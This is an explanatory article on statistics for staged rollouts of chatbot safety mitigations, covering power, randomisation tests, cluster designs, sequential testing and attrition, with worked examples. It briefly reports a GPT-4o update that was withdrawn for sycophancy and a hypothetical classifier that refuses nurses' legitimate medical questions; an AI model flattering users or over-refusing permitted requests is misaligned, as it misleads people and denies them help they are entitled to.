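A company that finds no significant spillover may have too little data to detect it. A test's validity only limits its rate of false alarms. A test that ignored the data and rejected the hypothesis of no spillover at random 5% of the time would be valid at the 5% level, but its power would also be 5%.

No test has good power against every kind of spillover. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any test of the no-spillover hypothesis, the worst-case rates of false rejection and of missed spillover add up to at least one. In the worst case, then, no test does better than one that ignores the data, even with more data or stronger spillover. For example, a separate coin toss could determine each user's outcome under each possible assignment of all users. Everyone's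 outcome would then depend on everyone else's treatment. But the company would observe outcomes under only one assignment, and it couldn't distinguish them from coin tosses unaffected by other people's treatment.

An analyst therefore has to work out power for a particular form of spillover. Gao and colleagues did this for spillover that depends linearly on averages over a user's contacts, and found a test whose power approaches 100% as the amount of data grows.

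### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the test compares two equal groups of control users, one whose contacts have the mitigation and one whose contacts don't. A share $p$ of conversations is harmful, and spillover changes that share by $\delta$. For 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

conversations. The 16 is a rounded value of $2(1.96+0.84)^2$. A difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out for 80% of results to get there.

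For example, the harm rate might be 0.05%, the share of queries that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged. If spillover changes this rate by a tenth, $\delta$ is 0.00005 and each group needs about 3.2 million conversations. If it changes the rate by half, each group needs about 128,000.

The formula treats conversations as independent, but one person's conversations resemble each other. If every user has $m$ conversations, and the outcomes of two conversations by the same user have a correlation of $r$, the company has to multiply $n$ by

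$$1+(m-1)r.$$

Suppose one user in 100 produces all the harm, and 5% of those users' conversations are harmful. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but $r$ is about 0.05. With 20 conversations per user, the test needs about 6.2 million conversations, from 310,000 users, instead of 3.2 million. The company needs the extra data because chance decides how many of the harmful users end up in each group.

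The company can avoid most of this work by using only focal accounts with at least one harmful completion in the silent phase before the rollout. The harm rate in these accounts is 5%, so detecting a change of a tenth in that rate takes about 30,400 conversations from 1,520 users in each group. Only about 64% of the harmful users would have a harmful completion in a silent phase of 20 conversations each, so the company would still have to screen about 475,000 accounts, compared with 620,000 for the unrestricted test. But if a classifier can do the screening, people or models have to judge only about 61,000 conversations during the rollout instead of 12.4 million. The restricted test can't detect spillover onto users who had caused no harm before.

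### When exposure hardly varies

Two equal groups are the best case. Yanagi and Sei (2022), in *Improving Randomization Tests under Interference Based on Power Analysis*, derived a formula for randomisation tests that compare two exposures. Apart from the number of possible assignments, power depends only on

$$\Theta=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{N\,q(1-q)(1-\omega)},$$

where $N$ is the number of focal units, $q$ is the share of them that are exposed, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their outcomes, and $\omega$ measures how much the possible assignments resemble each other. With many redraws, a two-sided test has 80% power when $\Theta$ is about 2.8. If half the units are exposed and $\omega$ is zero, this gives the rule of 16 again. The derivation assumes normally distributed outcomes and the same effect on everyone, but in Yanagi and Sei's simulations the formula also worked fairly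 well for skewed outcomes, especially in larger samples.

Early in a rollout, $q$ is small. If each focal user has one contact, only 1% of focal users are exposed at the 1% stage. The table gives the total number of independent conversations the test would need in that case.

| Share treated | To detect a 10% change | To detect a 50% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 162 million | 6.5 million |
| 5% | 34 million | 1.3 million |
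| 10% | 18 million | 710,000 |
| 25% | 8.5 million | 340,000 |
| 50% | 6.4 million | 256,000 |

The overlap $\omega$ matters when some users are exposed under almost any assignment. Suppose each redraw exposes half the focal users, and any two redraws give 87.5% of the focal users the same exposure. Then $\omega$ is 0.75, and the test needs four times as many users.

Users with no links to other users don't help the test detect spillover. If only 5% of accounts share conversations with anyone, the company needs 20 times as many accounts as it would if they all did. Users whose contacts are all focal don't help either. When a random half of all users are focal, this excludes half of the users with one contact but only 6% of those with four.

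Spillover can also be hard to detect when users have many contacts, as on the Swarthmore network. If spillover depends on the share of a user's contacts who are treated, the required number of users grows in proportion to the number of contacts per user.

A poor candidate exposure can reduce power just as much. If its correlation with the true exposure is $c$, the test needs about $1/c^2$ times as many users as it would with the true exposure. Suppose spillover depends on the share treated among a user's four real contacts. If the candidate exposure is calculated from a list of only two of them, the correlation is 0.71 and the required sample doubles. If the list also contains two strangers, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the test needs four times as many users as with the true exposure.

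### Measuring power on past data

These formulas are good for a first estimate, but real accounts have uneven numbers of contacts and conversations. The company can find the power of its actual test by adding invented spillover to data from before the rollout:

1. Take each account's outcomes from the silent phase, when nobody had the mitigation.
2. Draw a mock assignment by the rollout's rule and choose the focal users.
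3. Add the invented effects. A count can't fall below zero, so delete harmful completions at random, for example 90% of those in treated accounts and 20% of those in control accounts with a treated contact.
4. Run the whole test, including its redraws, and record whether the p-value is 0.05 or less.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times. The share of rejections is the power. When it is near 80%, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

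The analyst should also run the simulation with the direct effect but no spillover. If the test then rejects clearly more than 5% of the time, the code has a mistake. Simulating spillover through a different exposure from the candidate is also useful, since the candidate is unlikely to be exactly right.

In a small example, eight focal accounts have 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 harmful completions in the silent phase. Each is linked to one other account, and the company will treat four of the eight linked accounts. There are 70 ways to choose the four, so we can try every possible mock assignment.

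| Invented effect of a treated link | Assignments in which the test rejects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 70 | 3% |
| 3 fewer harmful completions | 4 of 70 | 6% |
| 6 fewer | 30 of 70 | 43% |
| 8 fewer | 70 of 70 | 100% |

The test would almost never detect a fall of three, about a fifth of the average. Suppose, however, that the silent phase had two periods, and the accounts' counts changed between them by −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1 and +1. A test that used changes instead of counts would detect a fall of three under all 70 assignments.

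### Choices that raise power

In Yanagi and Sei's formula, the number of possible assignments matters much less than $\Theta$, which grows with the number of focal users. But each user made focal leaves one fewer auxiliary user. If the analyst picks a random share $f$ of users as focal, the information in the test is roughly proportional to $f(1-f)$. The test is therefore most informative when half of users are focal, and a focal group of 10% provides about 36% as much information as that.

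Which users are in a biclique can matter more than its size, because users whose exposure never changes add no power. Yanagi and Sei therefore changed the search for bicliques to favour a high $\Theta$ over size. In simulations with 1,000 units on a map, this raised power in every setting they tried. Zhong suggests the pairwise test as a more practical alternative when a company can't find a biclique with enough users and assignments.

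Data from before the rollout can reduce noise, but subtracting an account's earlier outcome may do little for harmful completions. In the example where one user in 100 produces all the harm, an account's counts in two equal periods have a correlation of only about 0.51. Subtracting the earlier count from the later one therefore cuts the variance by only 2%. A regression on the earlier count cuts it by 26%, because it subtracts the fraction of that count that minimizes the variance.

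Earlier data helped far more in an experiment at Kuaishou that assigned clusters of users. Min and colleagues used it to adjust the share of users who returned within seven days. One covariate reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 88%, and several together reduced it by 94%, which is equivalent to having about 16 times as much data. Return visits are common and habitual, so a company shouldn't expect the same reduction for harmful completions. Their predictive model also gave a false positive rate of 8.5% at the 5% level, until they used it to predict only data it had not been trained on. A randomisation test avoids this problem if it uses only covariates from before the rollout and repeats the whole adjustment for every redraw of the assignment.

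The test that compares the same users over time can detect smaller spillover when the share of users treated rises more between stages. If the difference between treated and control users changes in proportion to that share, doubling the rise improves the test as much as having four times as many pairs. The number of pairs also depends on which stages are compared, because each pair needs a user who had the mitigation at both.

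| Stages compared | Users treated at both | Rise in share treated | Information, relative to 25% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 5 points | 1% |
| 10% and 25% | 10% | 15 points | 14% |
| 25% and 50% | 25% | 25 points | 100% |
| 10% and 50% | 10% | 40 points | 102% |
| 1% and 50% | 1% | 49 points | 15% |

Comparing the 10% and 50% stages detects spillover no better than comparing the 25% and 50% stages, and it leaves more time for news or adaptation to change the gap.

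### Assigning individuals and clusters side by side

A company that can change its design doesn't have to rely on differences in exposure that arise by chance. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, run two experiments at once:

1. Divide the users into clusters of equal size, keeping connected people together as far as possible.
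2. Randomly divide the clusters between two arms.
3. In one arm, assign users to treatment individually. In the other, assign whole clusters.
4. Estimate the treatment effect in each arm and compare the two estimates.

Without spillover, both arms estimate the same effect. With spillover they usually differ, because a treated user in the second arm has more treated contacts than one in the first. The statistic is

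$$T=\frac{\left|\hat\tau_{\text{individual}}-\hat\tau_{\text{cluster}}\right|}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sum of the estimated variances in the two arms. The test rejects if $T\ge 1/\sqrt\alpha$, which is 4.47 at the 5% level. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, then limits false rejections to 5%, as long as $\hat\sigma^2$ is no smaller than the true variance. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues could guarantee this only on average over possible assignments.

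The threshold is very conservative. If we assume $T$ is approximately normal, the threshold drops to 1.96 and the test needs less than a third as much data for 80% power, but the 5% limit then holds only approximately.

The test is valid even if the clusters are wrong, but its power depends on them. If treating all of a user's contacts changes the user's outcome by $\gamma$, the expected difference between the arms is about $\gamma$ times the average share of a user's contacts in the same cluster. In a simulation with 40 clusters of 1,000 people, that share was 5% in the worst case, and the test detected spillover 75% of the time when it was as large as the direct effect. When the share was 40%, the test almost always detected spillover a fifth as large as the direct effect.

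In 2016, LinkedIn used this design to test two changes to how it ranks posts in members' feeds, as described in *Detecting Network Effects* by Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues. The first experiment covered 20% of members for two weeks, and the second covered 36% for four weeks. The outcome was the number of sessions in which a member engaged with the feed. Neither experiment gave a significant result at first (p = 0.15 and 0.26).

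The researchers then subtracted each member's pre-experiment engagement. In the second experiment, the p-value fell to 0.048. In the first, the standard deviation fell to less than a third of its previous value, but the p-value rose to 0.42 because the difference between the arms shrank even more. Most of that difference had existed before the experiment began.

The p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence. It relies on the normal approximation and corresponds to a $T$ of about 2, far below 4.47. Saveski and colleagues' reported estimate and standard deviation would give a p-value of about 0.57. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues report the same p-value of 0.048 for an experiment that began in August with 3,000 clusters, but Saveski and colleagues describe one that began in November with 10,000.

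Min and colleagues report that Kuaishou found a much larger difference when it tested the same sharing features by assigning individual users and, at the same time, by assigning clusters of users. Shares rose by 7.8% with user assignment and by 26.6% with cluster assignment. With cluster assignment, 90% of shares stayed within the treated or control group, compared with 50% with user assignment. Min and colleagues don't report a formal test of the difference between the two estimates. The features were also designed to spread from user to user, so a safety classifier may produce much less spillover.

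A chatbot company could cluster users based on earlier shared conversations. This design would probably miss spillover through retraining, because both arms use the same retrained system.

### Estimating the effect of full release

The company can also use a staged rollout to estimate how much harm the mitigation will prevent when everyone has it, but this requires stronger assumptions than detecting spillover does.

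Cortez and colleagues use a method that doesn't require a contact list. They fit a curve to the average outcome of all users, treated and untreated, at each stage, and extend it to 100% of users treated. The curve is a polynomial whose degree is the largest number of people whose treatments act jointly on one person's outcome. If each person's treatment adds its own effect regardless of who else is treated, the degree is one and the curve is a straight line. Fitting a polynomial of degree $\beta$ requires measurements at $\beta+1$ different shares of users treated, including one measurement before the release.

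In the invented rollout where fewer harmful prompts circulated, the harm rate over all users was 10.75 before the release, 9.4 at the 10% stage and 5.5 at the 50% stage. A straight line through the first and last figures predicts a rate of 0.25 at full release. The true rate is 4. A curve of degree two gets it exactly right:

$$9(10.75)-12.5(9.4)+4.5(5.5)=4.$$

The example needs degree two because other users' treatment affected control users but not treated ones, so its effect depends on a user's own treatment.

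The large weights also magnify errors. If the measured rate at the 10% stage is too high by 0.1, the prediction is too low by 1.25. Measuring at 0%, 25% and 50% instead would reduce the noise in the estimated effect by about a third, if each average is equally precise. This is why Cortez and colleagues get a smaller upper bound on the variance when the stages are further apart.

Their method assumes that the analyst knows the degree, that the network stays the same, and that outcomes don't change over time for other reasons. They suggest using people the treatment has not reached to correct for time trends, but a chatbot with a data loop may have no such people. Assuming a low degree also rules out spillover that appears only after many of a user's contacts have the mitigation.

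Boyarsky and colleagues instead have the analyst propose several models of spillover, each with its own network or formula. They fit each model to all stages but one, predict the omitted stage, and repeat this for every stage. The model with the smallest average squared error provides the estimate for full release.

In simulations with 1,000 users and five evenly spaced stages up to 50%, this procedure picked the wrong model 13% of the time. When half the users were treated in all five periods, it picked the wrong one 81% of the time, so the rising share of treated users provided most of the information. When the simulated outcomes also included personal differences and time trends, ordinary cross-validation picked the wrong model 11% of the time, compared with 20% for this procedure. The candidates included the correct model in all these simulations, but a company can't be sure that its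 own candidates will.

### Checking an assumed form of spillover

Once a company has chosen a model, it can test whether the model fits. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (Tiwari and Basu, August 2026) presents such a test. The analyst regresses outcomes on each user's own treatment and assumed exposure, then takes the residuals, the part of the outcomes the regression doesn't explain. If the model is right, the residuals should not depend on who was treated. The test statistic measures the relationship between users' residuals and their contacts' treatment. For each redrawn treatment assignment, the analyst predicts everyone's outcomes from the fitted model, fits the regression again, and recomputes the statistic.

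This test redraws everyone's treatment, so it needs no focal users. But its 5% limit holds only approximately in large samples, and it requires a cap on the number of contacts and a regression model that is approximately correct.

In simulations with 500 and 1,000 people, the test always detected spillover from contacts when the model left it out. The test was less reliable when the model included spillover from contacts but not from contacts of contacts. In one type of network, its power fell from 96% to 76% when the population doubled, apparently because the average number of contacts rose from 3.6 to 7.1.

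Tiwari and Basu also applied the test to 850 students in an American anti-bullying experiment. They did not reject a model in which spillover depends only on whether a student has at least one treated friend (p = 0.32). Nor did they reject a model without spillover at the 5% level (p = 0.055). A company with such a result can't use it to choose between the two models, and Gao and colleagues' proof means that no test can confirm a model of spillover from the experiment's data alone.

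## Running the test while the rollout continues

The tests described so far assume that the company fixes its schedule in advance and analyses the results once. But in real rollouts, engineers usually expand, pause or stop depending on what they see, users leave partway through, and the result of the spillover test affects which analysis comes next. These can push the rate of false alarms above 5%, though a company can usually prevent this by planning ahead.

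### When results decide the next stage

Suppose eight focal accounts have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 harmful completions. Each is linked to one auxiliary account with the same count, because people who share conversations tend to have similar habits. The company treats four of the auxiliary accounts at random, and the mitigation has no effect on anyone. The company has committed to test only for a decrease in harm. Its test rejects the hypothesis of no spillover if the focal accounts linked to treated accounts have counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 or of 1, 2, 3 and 5. These are 2 of the 70 possible assignments, so the test wrongly rejects 2.9% of the time.

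Suppose the company continues the rollout, and runs the test, only if the treated linked accounts average fewer than four harmful completions. Only 17 of the 70 assignments meet this condition, including both of the assignments for which the test rejects the hypothesis of no spillover. The test's false positive rate among rollouts that continue is therefore 2/17, or 12%. It is this high because the condition selects assignments in which the treated accounts had fewer harmful completions, and the contacts of such accounts also have few.

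Shuffling whole histories has the same problem. Some shuffles give the mitigation to heavy users at the first stage, which would have led the company to stop the rollout. Nobody could then have switched at the second stage, so those shuffled histories could never have happened.

A fixed focal group prevents this. Before the first stage, the company picks the focal group at random and fixes each member's assignment for the whole test. Some members have the mitigation from the first stage and the rest go without it. The company then bases every decision about the rollout on the focal group's outcomes alone. There seems to be no published proof that this keeps the test valid, but one can be deduced from the test's assumptions:

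1. Each auxiliary user has an independent random number and gets the mitigation once the rollout's threshold reaches that number.
2. If there is no spillover, the focal users' outcomes depend only on their own histories, so the auxiliary users' numbers can't affect them.
3. The decisions to expand, wait or stop depend only on those outcomes. The thresholds would therefore have been the same whatever numbers the auxiliary users had.
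4. Given the focal outcomes and the thresholds, the auxiliary users' numbers are still independent and uniformly distributed. Every reordering of their histories is as likely as the actual one, so the test is valid.

Decisions can also depend on outside events, such as a news story, as long as the auxiliary assignments didn't influence those events.

With a million accounts, the company might put 200,000 in the focal group and treat 5,000 of them from the 1% stage onwards. Rare faults are then harder to notice, because at the 25% stage 250,000 accounts have the mitigation but the company's decisions depend on only 5,000 of them. If a fault affects one treated account in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that it affects none of those 5,000. The company has to act on a serious fault wherever it appears, so it also needs a test that remains valid after an emergency decision.

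### Conditioning on the decisions taken

Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, give a general method for experiments whose design depends on earlier results. The analyst compares the actual assignment only with assignments that would have led to the same decisions. If $S(W)$ is the decision that follows from assignment $W$, and $W^*$ is a redraw, the p-value is

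$$p=P\big(T(W^*)\ge T(W)\;\big|\;S(W^*)=S(W)\big).$$

In the example, this leaves 17 assignments. If the treated linked accounts had counts of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the ordinary p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029, and the corrected one would be 2/17, or 0.12. Among rollouts that led to the same decision, the corrected test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time.

A simpler remedy is to discard the data that influenced the decision, but this can waste a lot of information. Freidling and colleagues compared this remedy with conditioning on the decision, using hypothetical trials built from a real blood-pressure trial. In each, the results for 2,000 patients determined which age group would supply another 200. When the chosen group was patients aged 80 and over, the test that conditioned on the decision rejected the hypothesis of no effect at the 10% level in 57% of trials, compared with 30% for the test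 that used only the second-stage data.

In a spillover test, it is hard to work out what the company would have decided under each redraw. If the decision depended on auxiliary users' outcomes, the no-spillover hypothesis isn't enough, because it doesn't determine how those users would have behaved with a different assignment. (The example avoids this problem by assuming that the mitigation does nothing.) The analyst would have to hold fixed the assignment of everyone whose outcomes influenced the decision, which could leave almost nobody to shuffle. Using a fixed focal group keeps the number of people held fixed small. The method's framework also has each person take part in only one stage, so it doesn't directly cover a rollout that follows the same users throughout.

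### Testing after every stage

A company would like to know about spillover as soon as there is enough evidence for it. But if it runs five independent tests at the 5% level, one after each stage, it has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Han and colleagues fix the number of stages in advance and leave sequential testing as an open problem.

Zhang and Zhao's nearly independent tests, which redraw only the set of users who switch at the current stage, partly solve this problem. Their theory implies a stopping rule, although it fixes the number of tests and doesn't state such a rule. Fisher's method rejects when the product of the p-values is small enough, and for three tests the limit is 0.0018. A p-value can't exceed 1, so later tests can never raise the product, and the company can reject as soon as the product reaches the limit. If the three p-values are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.04, the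 product is 0.03 after the second stage and 0.0012 after the third, so the company rejects at the third.

The same rule works when the company's decisions depend on auxiliary users' outcomes. Earlier results may determine whether a stage opens, but they don't influence which of the remaining control users switch if it opens. If a stage never opens, or an emergency interrupts it, the company sets that stage's p-value to 1, which can only make rejection less likely. The company still has to choose the focal group and the maximum number of stages before the rollout starts.

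Fisher's method gives every stage equal weight, although some stages contain much more information than others. Zhang and Zhao propose a weighted alternative,

$$p=\Phi\left(\sum_k w_k\,\Phi^{-1}(p_k)\right),\qquad w_k=\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda_k}{\sum_j\Lambda_j}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Lambda_k$ is the information from stage $k$, the inverse of the variance of its estimate. If the three stages have information in the ratio 1:3:5, the p-values above combine to 0.013, compared with 0.036 under Fisher's method. However, the company has to wait for all the planned stages, because a large p-value at the end can reverse the result.

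A company that wants to check every day can use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The company multiplies the e-values from successive batches of data and rejects the null hypothesis if the product ever reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the significance level of 0.05. *Multiple testing* (2026) lists the freedom to stop at any time among the advantages of e-values.

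Zampieri (2025), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, constructs such a test for medical trials by betting on which treatment each patient received. It tests for treatment effects, but the idea could be adapted to spillover. Suppose a focal account is linked to one auxiliary account that was still in the control group at the 10% stage. At the 25% stage, that linked account switches with probability 1/6. The analyst looks at the focal account's outcome before finding out whether the linked account switched. If harm fell, the analyst might bet as though the probability were 1/5. The stake then grows by a factor of (1/5)/(1/6), or 1.2, if the account switched, and shrinks by a factor of (4/5)/(5/6), or 0.96, if it didn't. Without spillover, the average factor is

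$$\tfrac16(1.2)+\tfrac56(0.96)=1.$$

The stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, however often the company looks.

However, the betting test has less power than a conventional test. Zampieri simulated trials large enough to give a conventional test 80% power, and the betting test detected the effect in only 48% to 50% of them. When it did detect the effect, it typically needed about half of the planned patients.

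An analyst can also convert p-values into e-values, for example with the formula $1/(2\sqrt p)$. The more obvious $1/p$ doesn't work because its expected value is infinite. The p-values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.04 become 0.91, 1.58 and 2.5. Their product is 3.6, far below the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis, although Fisher's method rejects it on the same data. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that tests based on such products have a false-positive rate below the allowed 5% and explains how to improve them. For a rollout with a few planned stages, the rule based on the product of p-values is probably the better choice.

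### Several focal groups and several metrics

Han and colleagues suggest doubling the average p-value over many randomly chosen focal groups, which is a strict correction. If ten groups give p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, seven are below 0.05, but the average is 0.04 and the combined p-value is 0.08. Choosing one focal group before the rollout makes the correction unnecessary, because every analyst has to use that group.

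Testing several metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. The company can test the main outcome at the 5% level and divide another 5% among the secondary outcomes. With four secondary outcomes, each would need a p-value of 0.0125 or less to count as significant.

This is needlessly strict if the metrics are closely related. The analyst can instead standardise each metric's statistic and record the largest one in every shuffle. A metric counts as significant if its actual statistic is above the 95th percentile of those maximums. When there is no spillover, the chance of any false alarm among the metrics is at most 5%. Adding a metric that measures nearly the same thing as another barely raises the maximums, so it reduces power only slightly.

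Running thousands of shuffles for many metrics can be slow. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) presents a method that can stop drawing shuffles early, and *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) applies the idea to many hypotheses at once. The second paper reports that the method needs far fewer shuffles than the classical test and has similar power. Stopping early saves computing time but doesn't correct for repeated looks at new data.

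### Users who leave or are banned

A classifier's refusals may drive some users away, and companies ban accounts for serious misuse. If the analyst drops auxiliary accounts whose users have left or been banned, the test can falsely indicate spillover.

In the eight-pair example, suppose the company treats the accounts linked to the focal accounts with 1, 3, 6 and 8 harmful completions. Those focal accounts average 4.5, and so do the other four. Then the two heaviest treated users, who are linked to the focal accounts with 6 and 8, leave because they are tired of refusals. If the analyst drops their pairs, the remaining focal accounts with treated links average only 2, and the mitigation appears to have reduced harm among its users' contacts. The analyst should therefore keep every auxiliary account in the test with its original assignment, even if its owner has left.

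Users leaving the study harm the test less if the focal group was chosen in advance. If there is no spillover of any kind, whether a focal user leaves depends only on that user's own history, so the same people are missing in every shuffle. The same applies to bans based on a user's own behaviour, so staff can suspend a dangerous focal account without invalidating the test.

If the company bans a whole group of linked accounts when one of them offends, its own policy creates spillover. When a control user gets a harmful reply, that user's contacts may lose their accounts, and the contacts' harmful completions then drop to zero. The test may correctly reject the no-spillover hypothesis even though no user has influenced another's behaviour.

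Dropping incomplete pairs when comparing the same users across stages can also cause false alarms. Suppose the company bans users who had an unusually bad first stage, and most of them are control users. The remaining control users had a quieter first stage than usual, so their counts tend to rise in the next stage, and the gap changes without any spillover.

Some outcomes, such as survey answers, are missing once a user leaves. Freidling and colleagues mention filling in the missing outcomes or reweighting the assignment probabilities of the remaining users, but they do not solve the problem for experiments whose design changes while they run.

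### Choosing the next analysis

Yanagi's two-stage correction, published in November 2026, deals with the distortion that arises when a spillover test determines which analysis is run next. Yanagi designed it for experiments that treat different shares of different groups, but says it can be extended to other designs.

If the spillover test does not reject the hypothesis of no spillover, the follow-up test compares treated and control users outside the focal group. It reuses the spillover test's redraws, except those in which that test would have rejected. This discards few redraws. In a reanalysis of part of the Malawi cash-transfer experiment, Yanagi kept about 90% of a million. None of four outcomes showed significant spillover at the 10% level. The follow-up test found some evidence that girls who were offered cash were less likely to have married (p = 0.076).

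After a rejection, the follow-up test compares two values of an assumed exposure, such as a user's own assignment combined with the share of the workspace treated. If the experiment has only two shares and the test compares treated and control users at one of them, the analyst can take a shortcut by fixing each workspace's share and each focal account's assignment, then redrawing the remaining assignments. Under the follow-up test's null hypothesis, every such redraw gives the same spillover result, so the analyst doesn't need to discard any.

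In Yanagi's simulations with 40 groups of three people, the corrected tests rejected true hypotheses between 9.6% and 10.3% of the time at the 10% level. But the correction can't help if the first test misses real spillover, which happened 43% of the time in one simulated case. The analyst would then have assumed there was none.

A simpler approach is to test for spillover on data up to the 25% stage, then test the mitigation's direct effect by comparing users who switch at the 50% stage with those who remain in control. The spillover result can't influence who switches, so it can't distort the second test. This approach uses less data than Yanagi's method but needs no special software.

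### Acting on the result

If the test does not reject the hypothesis of no spillover, the company can continue the rollout and analyse it as an ordinary A/B test, with one of these corrections. It should also report how much spillover the test would probably have detected.

After a rejection, the company should stop presenting the gap between treated and control users as the effect of full release. It can repeat the test on private conversations to see whether the spillover comes only from control users reading mitigated replies in shared ones. It can also vary the share of users treated from one workspace to another. For that design, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* includes a test of whether any untreated person's outcome falls as the treated share rises. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) also tests whether spillover goes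 in only one direction. It works in steps, each holding earlier units' treatments fixed, and then combines the p-values. If the company models the spillover, Tiwari and Basu's test can show that the model doesn't fit.

How fast to expand the rollout depends on the kind of spillover. If fewer harmful prompts are circulating, the gap between treated and untreated users understates the mitigation's benefit, which is a reason to expand sooner. If people are moving their misuse to untreated accounts, a partial release achieves little, so the company should avoid staying at a middle stage. If nurses stop asking about overdoses because the classifier refused their colleagues, the gap understates the harm to legitimate users, and the company should fix the classifier before expanding.

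### Withholding the mitigation

Any staged rollout leaves some users without the mitigation for a while. People harmed as a result may not use the chatbot themselves, and they never agreed to take part in an experiment.

A focal group doesn't necessarily increase the number of people who wait for the mitigation. In the example with a million accounts, 195,000 focal accounts go without it, but 750,000 accounts would be without it at the 25% stage anyway. Until the company wants to treat more than about 80% of users, the focal group affects who waits but not how many. The focal users always wait longest, though, and the company should be able to justify that.

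Delaying the rollout does more harm. Suppose the mitigation prevents 6 harmful completions per 10,000 conversations, and each account has five conversations a week. Staying at 25% for another week instead of going to 50%, perhaps to check whether the gap is stable at a constant share, allows about 750 more harmful completions. A better estimate may justify the delay if most of these are insults, but not if even one is a usable recipe for a weapon.

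Waiting is easiest to justify when the company doesn't know whether the mitigation does more good than harm, for example because a new classifier might refuse people who urgently need medical information. The company can also limit the risk by keeping its existing protections against the most dangerous requests on for everyone and testing only the new mitigation. It should give the focal group the mitigation as soon as all the auxiliary users have it, because the test then has no assignments left to shuffle.

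Immediate full release is right when the harm could be severe or irreversible, there is already good evidence that the mitigation works, and the company can quickly undo any damage from wrongful refusals. An example is a fix for a method of getting weapons instructions that is already circulating online. Speed also mattered more than measurement when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, because keeping a random half of users on the faulty model to look for spillover would have been hard to defend. In such cases, a company can study spillover later, using a mitigation that can be delayed a few weeks with little harm.
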